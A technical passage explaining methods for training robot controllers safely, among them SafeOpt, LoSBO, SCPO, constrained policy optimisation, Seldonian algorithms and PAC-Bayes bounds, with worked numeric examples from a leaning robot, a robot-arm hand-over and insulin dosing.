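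Each box has its own invariant set. The robot can safely switch boxes between runs, because every invariant set contains all the permitted starting states. Switching during a run may be unsafe, because the robot might be in a state that belongs to the old set but not to the new one.

Progress from moving the box slows as the weights approach the edge of the safe set, because the boxes get narrower there. Every move also requires a new proof. In tests by Lechner and colleagues, the most successful version of the search took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes to certify a controller with only 16 hidden units. Their experiments did not include the learning algorithm.

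## Searching outward from a safe controller by trial

When nobody can prove which settings are safe, a designer can run a controller and measure its safety margin, meaning how close it comes to failing. If this margin changes only gradually with the settings, each measurement is also evidence about nearby settings. A learning algorithm can then start from a working controller and try only settings that earlier trials indicate are safe.

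### Widening the safe range one trial at a time

The leaning robot's gain k is the product w1·w2, and each step multiplies the lean by a − k. A suitable safety margin is

margin = 1 − |a − k|

The margin is positive exactly when the lean shrinks, and the designer can measure it without knowing a. At k = 1, a lean of one degree becomes 0.2 degrees after one step, so the margin is 0.8.

The search makes a smoothness assumption, that the margin changes by at most as much as the gain does. The limit on this rate of change, here 1 per unit of gain, is called a Lipschitz constant and written L. The margin of 0.8 at k = 1 therefore means that every gain from 0.2 to 1.8 is safe. The robot tries 1.8 next and measures a margin of 0.4, which extends the upper limit to 2.2. The margin there is zero, so the search stops. The robot has found the whole stable range without a model of its body and without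 falling.

The search depends on L, the most that the designer assumes the margin can change per unit of gain. If the designer sets L to only 0.5, they will wrongly treat gains up to 2.6 as safe after the first trial. At a gain of 2.6, the robot swings to the opposite side at each step and leans 40 per cent further than before. Setting L to 2 is safe but slower. The upper limit on safe gains then rises from 1.4 to 1.8, 2.0 and 2.1, approaching 2.2 without reaching it.

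*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses this rule in an algorithm called LoSBO and adds an allowance E for measurement error. A new setting is clear if some earlier trial satisfies

measured margin − E − L × distance ≥ 0

With E = 0.1, LoSBO treats only the gains from 0.3 to 1.7 as safe after measuring 0.8 at k = 1. If L and E are large enough, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting. This holds only for the robot's body as it was during the trials, since a heavier load can make a previously safe gain unsafe.

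### SafeOpt on a quadrotor

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, in 2015. It is a safe form of Bayesian optimisation, which looks for good settings in as few trials as possible. The algorithm fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For each untried setting, the model gives a predicted score and a standard deviation, which is larger for settings far from any trial. A common version of SafeOpt tries a setting only if

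predicted score − β × standard deviation ≥ threshold

The number β sets how cautious the search is. Suppose the score is the leaning robot's margin, the threshold is zero and β is 2. The algorithm can try a gain with a predicted margin of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.2, because the lower bound is 0.1. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the lower bound is −0.1 and the algorithm does not try that gain.

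In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to use safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot. Their quadrotor had to move one metre and settle. They tuned two gains, one for position error and one for speed, and scored each setting over five seconds of flight. The starting gains were stable but performed poorly.

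Among the settings it had cleared, SafeOpt looked for those that might beat the best one so far and those whose trial might clear new ones, then tried whichever had the most uncertain score. The first flights used gains close to the starting ones, later flights used more widely spread gains to enlarge the safe region, and the last flights refined the best gains. None of the settings tried in 30 experiments scored below the threshold, and the final controller responded quickly and smoothly. The list of 10,000 possible settings deliberately included some that were certain to crash the quadrotor. An ordinary Bayesian optimisation algorithm would have started with a setting that made it unstable.

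SafeOpt's safety threshold applied to flight performance, because an unstable controller usually scores much worse if the flight is long enough. This threshold would not protect a bystander from a quadrotor that flies well but too close. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety limits, so a designer can require both good performance and a minimum distance from people.

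### When the statistical model is too confident

Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2, a rule of thumb. Theory provides values of β that guarantee safety with a chosen probability, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) found in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that most implementations replace them with a constant and so lose the guarantee. Thirty experiments without a violation cannot replace that guarantee, because if each had carried an independent 5 per cent risk of a violation, all 30 would still have been safe about one time in five.

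*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* measured the effect on an artificial problem with one adjustable number. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2, and in none with a valid β.

However, calculating a valid β requires an upper limit on the function's norm, which is larger for functions that vary more strongly. The true norm in the test was 10. When the researchers set the limit to 2.5, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe, although the algorithm was supposed to keep the risk to 1 per cent. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no way to work out a reliable limit from what they know about a machine.

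LoSBO avoids the problem by using the Gaussian process only to choose among settings that already pass the Lipschitz rule. A poor statistical model may slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. An engineer can sometimes derive L from physics or a detailed simulation, but estimating it from trials is circular, because those trials would have to be safe already. The estimate can also be wrong. The leaning robot has a margin of 0.9 at both k = 1.1 and k = 1.3, so a designer who tried only these two gains might conclude that the margin never changes and that every gain is safe.

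Measurement errors cause a similar difficulty. Most safe Bayesian optimisation algorithms assume the errors are equally strong for every setting and very large ones are extremely rare. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) drop both assumptions and calculate a limit on the errors that holds with high probability. They used their algorithm to tune a controller for a simulated Franka robot arm.

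### Results on real robots

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that used Bayesian optimisation on physical machines. Only 16 used methods meant to keep every trial safe, while 57 used the basic method, which has no safety limits. The safe methods tuned controllers for quadrotors, pendulums, electric drives and a legged robot, among others. One team that used a safe method to tune an autonomous racing car still reported safety violations, because the settings of its Gaussian process were wrong.

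The vast majority of the 110 papers tuned fewer than ten numbers. Stenger and colleagues explain that Bayesian optimisation may need only tens of experiments because an engineer has already chosen a controller structure that suits the task. Deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions to train a network without such a structure. However, the tuned controller can be no better than the chosen structure allows.

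### Why thousands of weights are harder

SafeOpt normally searches a list of possible settings. With 100 values for each gain, two gains have 10,000 combinations and ten gains have 10^20. Each trial also shows a smaller share of the space to be safe as the number of gains grows. The disc that a trial shows to be safe in two dimensions fills 79 per cent of the smallest square around it, but the corresponding ball in ten dimensions fills 0.25 per cent of the box around it.

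The smoothness constant can grow too. Suppose the leaning robot searches over its two weights instead of the gain, and each weight may be as large as 1.5. Moving the weights a short distance can then change the margin by up to 2.1 times that distance. The margin of 0.8 at (1, 1) therefore guarantees safety within a radius of 0.38, where the gain reaches only 1.6 instead of 1.8. If w1 may be as large as 1,000, the radius shrinks to less than 0.001.

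Computing time is another limit, because fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, as Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) point out in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Schoellig and colleagues still list tuning more parameters and safety during tuning as topics for further research.

### Attempts to search more parameters

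One remedy is to search along a single line at a time, as LineBO does (*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, 2019). The known safe set on a line is always an interval, so it can grow only at its two ends. LineBO has worked with up to 40 parameters. The paper proves that the search stays safe but, as Usmanova and colleagues note, does not prove that it reaches a good setting when there are safety limits.

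Usmanova and colleagues do not use a Gaussian process. They add a term to the objective that grows without limit as the margin approaches zero, and use smoothness constants to keep each step short enough to stay inside the safe set. The number of measurements their theory requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, whereas SafeOpt's may grow exponentially. That is a large improvement, but for a network with 3 million weights, the square is still 9 trillion. Halving the permitted error can also multiply the number of measurements by 128.

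Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, tuned a controller with 3,575 parameters for a simulated arm and hand, which had to use 55 muscles to turn a bottle upright and hold it. They first reduced the search to 325 parameters by grouping muscles that usually act together. Their algorithm, HdSafeBO, learned the task more efficiently than the other methods tested and tried fewer unsafe settings.

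HdSafeBO achieves this by relaxing the safety requirement. SafeOpt tries a setting if a pessimistic prediction of its safety is acceptable, while HdSafeBO needs only an optimistic one. According to the paper's theory, this is permissible only if the designer accepts a guaranteed minimum chance of safety below one half for each trial. On artificial test functions, however, 81 per cent of the settings were safe, compared with 77 or 78 per cent for the other methods.

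Wei and colleagues also used HdSafeBO on a paralysed patient with electrodes implanted in the spinal cord. The method adjusted the electrodes and the current to activate chosen leg muscles, starting from 132 settings based on clinical knowledge. In 504 further trials over a month, it improved control of seven of the eight target muscles. Three of its settings were unsafe and caused large leg movements, but no pain or injury.

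*High-Dimensional Surrogate Modeling for Closed-Loop Learning of Neural-Network-Parameterized Model Predictive Control* (2025) replaces the usual Gaussian process with a model based on Bayesian neural networks. In simulation, it kept learning with more than 1,000 controller parameters, but the paper leaves safety to future work.

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) describes an algorithm that searches for the smallest network that can do the job safely. The algorithm makes pairs of opposite random changes to the weights and moves toward the changes that score better on reward and safety. If a later check finds a scenario in which the network fails, the algorithm adds that scenario to the training set and starts again. The search can therefore try unsafe networks along the way.

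### Adding a network to a backup controller

Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, adjust all of a network's weights but start from a simple controller already known to be safe. Their method, SCPO, adds the network's output to the commands of this backup controller. The last layer's weights all start at zero, so the network outputs zero and the robot at first behaves as it would under the backup controller alone. Very close to the target state, the backup controller always acts alone.

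The designer supplies a set of test scenarios and one or more harm measures g, each of which must stay at or below zero. To keep the robot stable, these measures can require that the commands stay within the motors' limits, that the robot stays in a given region, and that a Lyapunov function keeps falling. Each round of training then has five steps:

1. An ordinary learning step proposes a change to the weights.
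2. SCPO runs the scenarios with the proposed weights, records g, and stores the result with those of other recent proposals.
3. It uses the stored results to calculate a cautious upper limit on g for other changes to the weights.
4. It looks for the combination of stored changes that is closest to the proposal and keeps this limit at or below zero. This is the projection. A further search may shorten the step to make sure that the task score improves.
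5. It runs the scenarios again with the corrected weights. If g is positive anywhere, it makes the limit more cautious and repeats the correction. Otherwise, it accepts the weights.

The limit in the third step comes from a smoothness assumption about how fast the slope of g can change:

new g ≤ present g + slope × change + (ℓ/2) × (size of change)²

The slope is unknown, so SCPO estimates it from the stored results and adds a further allowance for the error. The number ℓ plays a similar role to L in LoSBO. SCPO searches only combinations of stored changes, so the size of the projection problem depends on the number of stored changes, not the number of weights. This makes SCPO more practical for large networks than searching the whole weight space.

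For example, suppose the leaning robot's backup controller pushes by −0.7·x and a one-weight network adds −v·x. Each step then multiplies the lean by 0.5 − v, and a smooth harm measure is

g(v) = (0.5 − v)² − 1

At v = 0, g is −0.75. If the learning step proposes v = 2, the test run gives g = 1.25, which is unsafe. With ℓ at its correct value of 2, SCPO takes only 12 per cent of the proposed step, and v becomes 0.23. This is very cautious, since v could safely have gone almost to 1.5. If the learning step had proposed v = 0.5, SCPO could have accepted it unchanged.

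### What SCPO did in simulation

In the first experiment, a network had to imitate the curve sin x + sin 3x + sin 7x while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, although parts of the curve lie outside this range. SCPO checked the output at 64 points. The network it trained followed the curve inside the range and flattened out at the limits. A network trained with a penalty did not stay strictly within the range, even though its training used the slope of the constraint, which SCPO has to estimate.

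The second experiment was closer to robotics. The controller had to push a simulated object along a line and bring it to rest at a target. The backup controller could already do this. The network was trained to imitate a deliberately bad expert that pushed too hard and erratically, but SCPO let it copy the expert only to the extent that the Lyapunov function kept decreasing. The trained controller became more like the expert and still stabilised the object from the same region as the backup controller, whereas the expert failed in a substantial part of that region.

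These are small problems. The first has no robot, and the second has only two state variables, so neither shows how SCPO would perform on a humanoid.

### What SCPO's guarantee assumes

Cao and colleagues prove that if the starting controller is safe and each correction meets the limit, every later controller is safe too. The proof requires a large enough ℓ, which is hard to calculate for a neural network, so in practice they start with the steepest change seen between sampled updates. The true value may be higher, as with the leaning robot's two gains that had the same margin.

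The final check catches many of these errors, but only in the chosen scenarios. The stability proof requires the conditions to hold at every state in the region. Cao and colleagues test only a finite set of scenarios and leave the question of how best to choose them to future work. For example, if every scenario starts the robot leaning at no more than 0.4 degrees, the tests cannot reveal that a weak motor fails to bring it back from 0.6 degrees.

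SCPO also has to test each proposal before correcting it. The proposal may be unsafe, so these tests should take place in a simulator if a failure could hurt somebody. If the simulator is inaccurate, a network that SCPO accepts may still fail on the real robot. SafeOpt is stricter because it tests only settings it has already judged safe.

The search can also get stuck when every combination of stored changes would break the limit, because SCPO cannot find a new direction by itself. Certified boxes of weights have the same weakness near the edge of the safe set, but every network inside a box is proven safe.

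### Limiting the average cost

*Constrained policy optimisation*, or CPO, can also train a whole network, but it uses a weaker definition of safety. It solves a constrained Markov decision process, which is a reinforcement learning problem with costs as well as rewards. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies

expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designer chooses. Later costs usually count for less, as later rewards do. The designer does not have to choose a penalty multiplier, but the limit applies only to an average. If each injury costs 1 and d is 0.01 per hand-over, a robot arm that injures the worker in three of 300 hand-overs is within the limit.

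*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO; Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) starts each update by running the current policy and using those runs to estimate how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then takes the best step that keeps the estimated cost within d and the new policy close to the old one. Staying close matters because the new policy may lead the robot into states that the old one rarely visited.

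Even if the estimates are exact for the states that the old policy visits, the new policy can exceed the limit. The paper proves that its expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how far the policy may change, γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight, and ε measures how much the new policy's actions could change the expected cost in the worst state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400 times ε, so the guarantee may allow a large violation. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that keeps the expected cost within d throughout training, but its steps may be too small to be practical.

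CPO trained networks with thousands of weights for simulated walking robots while largely enforcing the limits. SafeOpt usually handles far fewer parameters, but it is designed to keep every trial above a threshold. CPO allows individual runs to cause harm and may exceed even its average limit during training.

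## A statistical safety test before a new controller is used

CPO can exceed its limit because it adopts a new policy based on an estimate, without checking the policy first. A designer can add that check, so that the algorithm searches every network in Θ but returns one only if enough data show that it meets the limit on harm. Thomas and colleagues proposed this solution to the problem of the robot and its network. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Asimov's *Foundation* who relies on probabilities instead of fixed laws.

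### A constraint on the algorithm

A learning algorithm a turns data D into a weight setting, a(D). The data depend on chance, because another week of work would have produced different recordings, so the returned weights depend on chance too. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm's designer must ensure that this guarantee holds. The user supplies only the harm measure g and the permitted chance of failure δ, and nobody has to describe the set of safe weights.

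A particular network on a particular robot either meets the limit or doesn't, so its probability of being safe is always 0 or 1. Requiring the chosen network to be safe with a probability of 95 per cent would therefore bring back the original problem of finding the safe set.

The Seldonian constraint applies to the network that the algorithm finally returns, so testing each network separately with 95 per cent confidence is not enough to satisfy it. Thomas and colleagues show that an algorithm that picks the best-scoring network among those that pass can return an unsafe one far more than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose the algorithm tests twenty unsafe networks on separate recordings, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, and the algorithm may then return it.

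### What δ means

δ limits the probability that the whole process of recording data and training produces a policy that breaks the limit on harm. It is easy to confuse with the rate of harm itself. Suppose a robot arm may hurt the worker in at most 5 per cent of hand-overs, and δ is also 0.05. If a hundred factories each recorded their own data and ran the algorithm, one would expect at most about five of them to get a policy that breaks the 5 per cent limit. δ does not restrict how far those policies exceed it, so the arm might hurt the worker in 6 per cent of hand-overs or in 60 per cent.

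UMass' *Advanced Topics* separates the two numbers by writing one probability inside the other:

Pr( Pr(harm | a(D)) ≤ p ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner limit, p, is the permitted rate of harm. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for producing control policies with statistical guarantees, also uses two numbers, ε and δ. With confidence 1 − δ, there is at most an ε chance of a scenario in which the policy breaks a safety rule or earns less than a guaranteed reward. A manager who wants a safer arm would therefore lower p or ε, since lowering δ only increases the confidence that the arm meets the same limit.

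### Splitting the data

UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* sets out a procedure with four steps:

1. Split the data into candidate data, D₁, and safety data, D₂.
2. Use D₁ to choose one policy, the candidate.
3. Use D₂ to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's g that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. If this upper limit is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise, return No Solution Found.

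The guarantee comes entirely from the last two steps. Any learning algorithm can produce the candidate, including one that trains a large network, as long as the algorithm has not used D₂. A candidate trained on D₂ might have learned to avoid the accidents recorded there without being safer in general.

A candidate policy chosen only for its score will often fail the test, so the algorithm looks for the best score among policies predicted to pass. It predicts the result by applying the test's formula to D₁. These predictions tend to be too optimistic, because the search favours policies that happen to look safe on D₁. To compensate, the procedure doubles the safety margin in the prediction, which UMass calls "a hack". How best to divide the data is an open question. Thomas and colleagues put 20 per cent into D₁ and 80 per cent into D₂ in their regression algorithms.

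No Solution Found always counts as safe, so an algorithm that always returned it would satisfy the constraint but be useless. For the robot arm, this result normally means keeping the current controller. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not suit applications that require a new solution regardless of the data.

### How many episodes the test needs

Suppose the safety data contain 1,000 hand-overs by the candidate, and labels on each episode show that the worker was hurt in 20 of them. The permitted rate of harm is 5 per cent, so g is the candidate's true rate minus 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues added to their measured error. For m independent values that lie in a range of width b, the upper limit on the true average is

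observed average + b·√(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

The labels are 0 or 1, so b is 1, and with δ = 0.05, 1,000 hand-overs again give a margin of 3.9 percentage points. If the observed rate is 2 per cent, the upper limit is 5.9 per cent, and the algorithm returns No Solution Found. With 5,000 hand-overs and the same rate, the margin shrinks to 1.7 points and the upper limit to 3.7 per cent, so the algorithm returns the candidate. About 1,700 hand-overs would have been enough at the same rate.

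Hoeffding's inequality is valid for any distribution of values within the range, which makes it cautious. Student's t-test also uses the spread of the observed values and gives an upper limit of 2.7 per cent for the 1,000 hand-overs. However, it assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is usually only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind. They argue that such algorithms are often the practical choice, because strict ones can need too much data.

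The t-test's assumption of a normal distribution is least reliable when harm is rare. If the arm completes 100 hand-overs without harm, every label is the same and the t-test gives an upper limit of zero. Yet a policy that hurts the worker once in 50 hand-overs on average would complete 100 without harm about 13 per cent of the time. For simple yes-or-no labels, a designer can instead use an exact binomial calculation, which does not need this assumption. It gives an upper limit of about 2.9 per cent for the 1,000 hand-overs.

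### Judging a new controller by the old one's recordings

In that example, the candidate itself carried out the hand-overs. This is reasonable in a simulator, but a worker should not be asked to stand beside an untested network for 1,000 trials. A factory's existing recordings come from its current controller. *Advanced Topics* points out that an algorithm cannot simply apply a new policy to these recordings, because a different policy would have produced different recordings.

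Importance weighting is a common way to estimate how a new policy would perform from episodes recorded under the present one. It gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would produce more often. Suppose the present controller chooses at random, making a slow movement in 80 per cent of hand-overs and a quick one in 20 per cent. The candidate would make the slow movement in 40 per cent and the quick one in 60 per cent. Each recorded slow hand-over then gets a weight of 0.5 (40/80), and each quick one gets a weight of 3 (60/20).

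| Movement | Recordings | Harmful | Present probability | Candidate's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 800 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Quick | 200 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

Each weight is the candidate's probability divided by the present one. The estimated rate of harm under the candidate is

(8 × 0.5 + 12 × 3)/1,000 = 4 per cent

The present controller's rate is 2 per cent, so the candidate would probably double it. The designer has learned this without letting the candidate move the arm. But the estimate is less certain than one from the candidate's own hand-overs, because a weighted label can be as large as 3. That makes b equal to 3 and increases Hoeffding's margin from 3.9 to 11.6 points.

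The present controller must also sometimes take any action the candidate might take. If it always gives the same command in a given situation, its recordings contain no evidence about any other command there. Thomas and colleagues therefore call some variation in the policy essential. But random variation in the commands to a robot arm may endanger a worker beside it.

Long episodes cause a more serious problem. In a real hand-over, each of the 500 commands has its own ratio, and the weight of the episode is the product of these ratios. If the candidate is 10 per cent more likely than the present controller to give each recorded command, the ratio is 1.1 at every step. After 100 steps, the weight is about 13,800, and after 500 it is about 5 × 10^20. If the candidate is 10 per cent less likely to give each command, the weight after 100 steps is only 0.00003.

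A few recordings can then determine the whole estimate. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so if that weight is 13,800 rather than 1, the designer needs about 190 million times as many episodes to get the same margin.

Thomas and colleagues avoid the product by choosing the policy at random once per episode instead of randomizing each action. The leaning robot, for instance, could draw a gain between 0.5 and 1.9 before each run and keep it until the end. Each run then has a single ratio, however long it lasts.

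Importance sampling works for one or two adjustable numbers but not for a large network. Suppose a robot draws each of 3 million weights from a normal distribution before a run, and the designer wants to evaluate new distributions whose means have all moved by a hundredth of a standard deviation. A typical recording would have an importance weight of about 10^−65. UMass' *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists research on an alternative that predicts the new policy's results with a learned model. These predictions vary less between data sets, but they can be wrong if the model is wrong.

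### The insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested their reinforcement learning algorithm on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over years, and too much can make it dangerously low within hours. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials of treatment policies. Each episode was one day with three meals, whose times and sizes varied at random.

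The policy was a short formula for the dose before each meal:

dose = (blood sugar − target)/CF + carbohydrates in the meal/CR

The controller has only two adjustable numbers, CF and CR. A physician supplies a range for each, and the present treatment draws a new pair from these ranges every day. The algorithm tested whether it would be better to draw the pair from one of 27 smaller rectangles, each covering a quarter of the area spanned by the two ranges. It measured harm as the amount of low blood sugar relative to the present treatment, with much larger penalties for severe cases.

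Because there were only 27 options, the algorithm tested them all on the same days instead of splitting its data. It divided δ, which was 0.05, among the tests to keep the total chance of a mistake within δ. The algorithm was quasi-Seldonian because it used t-tests.

Across 200 simulated trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a treatment that increased low blood sugar. An otherwise similar algorithm without the safety test often did so when it had little data, even though its score penalised low blood sugar. In 2017, Thomas and colleagues reported that the Seldonian algorithm could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. The 2019 version of the paper gives one to five months, but equates five months with "roughly 180 days", which is closer to six.

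The safety test added little delay. The ordinary algorithm needed about 75 days of data before roughly 95 per cent of its trials were safe, and the Seldonian algorithm began to return new treatments often at about the same point.

Thomas and colleagues argue that the physician's ranges alone did not make the problem safe. The ranges included pairs that caused frequent low blood sugar, and the ordinary algorithm did harm within them. They also repeated the experiment with all ten of the simulator's adults, for some of whom the ranges were a poor choice. The rate of unsafe results stayed well below 5 per cent.

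The treatment increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the harm measure did not cover. When the researchers used this time as the harm measure instead, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials. This was correct, because each of the 27 options either increased that time or lowered the score.

### Tests on neural networks

A robot's network can have millions of weights, far more than the two numbers in the insulin formula. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a neural-network policy would need the version that splits the data, since it does not assume a short list of options. The safety test's formula depends on the number of episodes and the spread or range of the results, but not on the number of weights. A network with 3 million weights therefore needs no more safety data than one with two, if it can generate its own episodes.

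*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies this version to networks much larger than a typical robot controller. The researchers fine-tuned three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights each. Each candidate wrote new answers to prompts held back from training, so the researchers did not need importance weighting. A separate network, trained on people's judgements of which answers were more harmful, scored the new answers, and the researchers used a t-test on the scores to decide whether to return the candidate.

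The method produced safe models with high probability and did better on helpfulness and harmlessness than earlier methods. However, the guarantee applies to the scoring network's estimate of harm, which may differ from a person's judgement. An untested language model can write a harmful answer without anybody outside the laboratory reading it, but a robot arm would need a simulator or an empty room for the same kind of test.

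The Seldonian algorithms closest to robotics have been used on simpler controllers than neural networks. Thomas and colleagues count the safe Bayesian optimisation of Berkenkamp and colleagues as quasi-Seldonian, but it tuned a few settings of a conventional controller. The follow-up research in UMass' toolkit covers subjects such as fairness, changing environments and corrupted data, but not neural networks that control robots. How well the method would work on them is therefore still an open question.

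### Blending a safe policy with an untested one

No Solution Found leaves the designer with the old policy, even if a small change towards the new one would have been acceptable. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the old policy's data to decide how far the change may go. Their method needs a safe policy and an optimised but untested one, and combines them with the formula

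blended probability ∝ min(optimised probability, β × safe probability)

The method rescales the results to add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a large enough β gives the optimised one.

Suppose the safe policy is the present controller from the hand-over example, which chooses the slow movement with probability 0.8 and the quick one with probability 0.2. The optimised policy chooses them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The slow movement causes harm in 1 per cent of cases and the quick one in 6 per cent, so the optimised policy would hurt the worker in 5.5 per cent of hand-overs. With β = 0.75, the formula gives 0.1 for slow and 0.15 for quick. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.4 and 0.6, and the resulting policy would be expected to hurt the worker in 4 per cent of hand-overs.

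The algorithm finds β by starting with a small value and increasing it step by step. At each value, it reweights the safe policy's recordings to estimate the blended policy's expected loss. It adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to allow for what the data might have missed. It stops at the last value before the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance, α. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then at most

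α + max(α, B − α)·ε

B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the chosen β could change if one recording were different. The proof assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so in practice the method approximates them.

This guarantee differs from a Seldonian one because it averages over possible data sets. If half of all data sets led to a policy that caused no harm and half to one with a 10 per cent rate of harm, the average would be 5 per cent. That would meet a 5 per cent limit on expected loss, but a Seldonian algorithm with the same limit may return a policy that exceeds it for at most a fraction δ of data sets. A Seldonian algorithm does not, however, limit how much harm those rare policies can do. With a limit of 5 per cent and δ = 0.05, the average rate of harm could reach 9.75 per cent if the unsafe policies hurt the worker every time.

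None of the experiments in the paper controlled a robot. One used data on a robot arm's movements, but the algorithm was choosing which records to learn from. In another, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols in a task meant to resemble designing biological molecules. Without the method, the share of invalid sequences soon passed 80 per cent. A moderate limit reduced this share and produced slightly better sequences, because the search wasted fewer attempts.

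Applying the method to a moving arm would take extra work, because the method can generate an action from one policy and discard it before use. This is easy with a written sequence or a planned movement, but an arm that chooses its commands one by one cannot discard a hand-over it has already carried out. If the designer instead blended the policies at each command, the weights of all 500 commands would multiply again.

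### PAC-Bayes bounds

Data set aside for the safety test cannot help train the policy, which is a real drawback when recordings are scarce. A designer could avoid splitting the data by testing every possible network with a stricter δ, as the insulin experiment did. With 1,000 hand-overs, dividing δ among 27 options increases Hoeffding's margin only from 3.9 to 5.6 points. But a network with 3 million 32-bit weights has so many possible versions that reaching a margin of 3 points would take about 37 billion hand-overs.

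PAC-Bayes bounds are a more economical way to use the same data twice. They apply to a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. The designer chooses a distribution P₀ before seeing the data, and the algorithm then uses N training examples to choose a better distribution, P. For costs between 0 and 1, a common form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

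true cost of P ≤ observed cost of P + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N))

KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from P₀ and is zero if they are the same. The penalty depends on how much the algorithm has learned from the data rather than on the number of networks it could have chosen.

Suppose P₀ gives ten controllers equal probabilities, and the algorithm ends up always choosing one of them. The divergence is then ln 10, or about 2.3, and with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the margin is 6.9 percentage points. For a network with 3 million weights, moving the average of every weight by a hundredth of a standard deviation gives a divergence of 150 and a margin of 28 points. Moving each by a tenth gives a divergence of 15,000, which makes the bound useless.

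Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, used bounds of this type to predict how well robots would perform in new environments. Each training example was a whole environment, such as a field of obstacles or an object to pick up. The method can be used without knowing how probable each environment is, but it requires the ability to run any policy in all the training environments, normally in a simulator.

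After training in 1,000 simulated environments, a wheeled robot with a depth sensor had a guaranteed collision-free rate of 87.9 per cent in new ones. After training on 2,000 objects, neural networks that controlled a simulated arm had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6 per cent at grasping new ones. A small drone had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6 per cent, and the real drone avoided obstacles in 18 of 20 trials.

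These results are useful because networks with camera-like inputs are very hard to verify by proof. But a robot near people needs a much stronger guarantee, since 88.6 per cent allows a collision in about one run in nine. The bound also averages over the distribution P. If P gave a probability of 2 per cent to a network that always hit somebody, the average cost would rise by only two percentage points.

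Later work applies the bounds to other controllers. *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) trains ten neural-network controllers, then fixes their weights and uses separate runs to learn how often to choose each one. This improved performance, but the guarantee for the robot model was loose because it assumed that errors grow as fast as possible and did not account for the stability of the closed loop. *PAC-DP* (2026) learns a distribution over the weights of a diffusion policy, a network that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) combines the bounds with stability guarantees, so that safety does not depend only on a controller's average performance.

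### How the statistical guarantee fails

If a designer responds to No Solution Found by adjusting the candidate and retesting it on the same safety data until one passes, the safety data have become training data and the guarantee no longer holds. UMass therefore requires entirely new safety data for every attempt.

The risks accumulate even with new data. Running a Seldonian algorithm k times can raise the chance of at least one unsafe result to kδ, or to certainty if kδ is above 1. For example, a factory might retrain its arm every week with δ = 0.05. If the weekly tests are independent and each has the full 5 per cent chance of passing an unsafe policy, the chance of passing at least one in a year is 93 per cent. The factory can keep the yearly risk at 5 per cent by dividing δ by 52. With 1,000 hand-overs a week, this increases Hoeffding's margin from 3.9 to 5.9 percentage points. Thomas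 and colleagues suggest a possible improvement using confidence sequences, which are limits that remain valid however often somebody checks them.

The probability that a policy is unsafe, given that it has passed the test, can be much higher than δ. Suppose δ is 0.05 and a faulty learning algorithm produces only unsafe candidates. The test rejects at least 95 per cent of them, but every candidate that passes is unsafe. The designer should therefore be suspicious of a single pass after a long series of failures.

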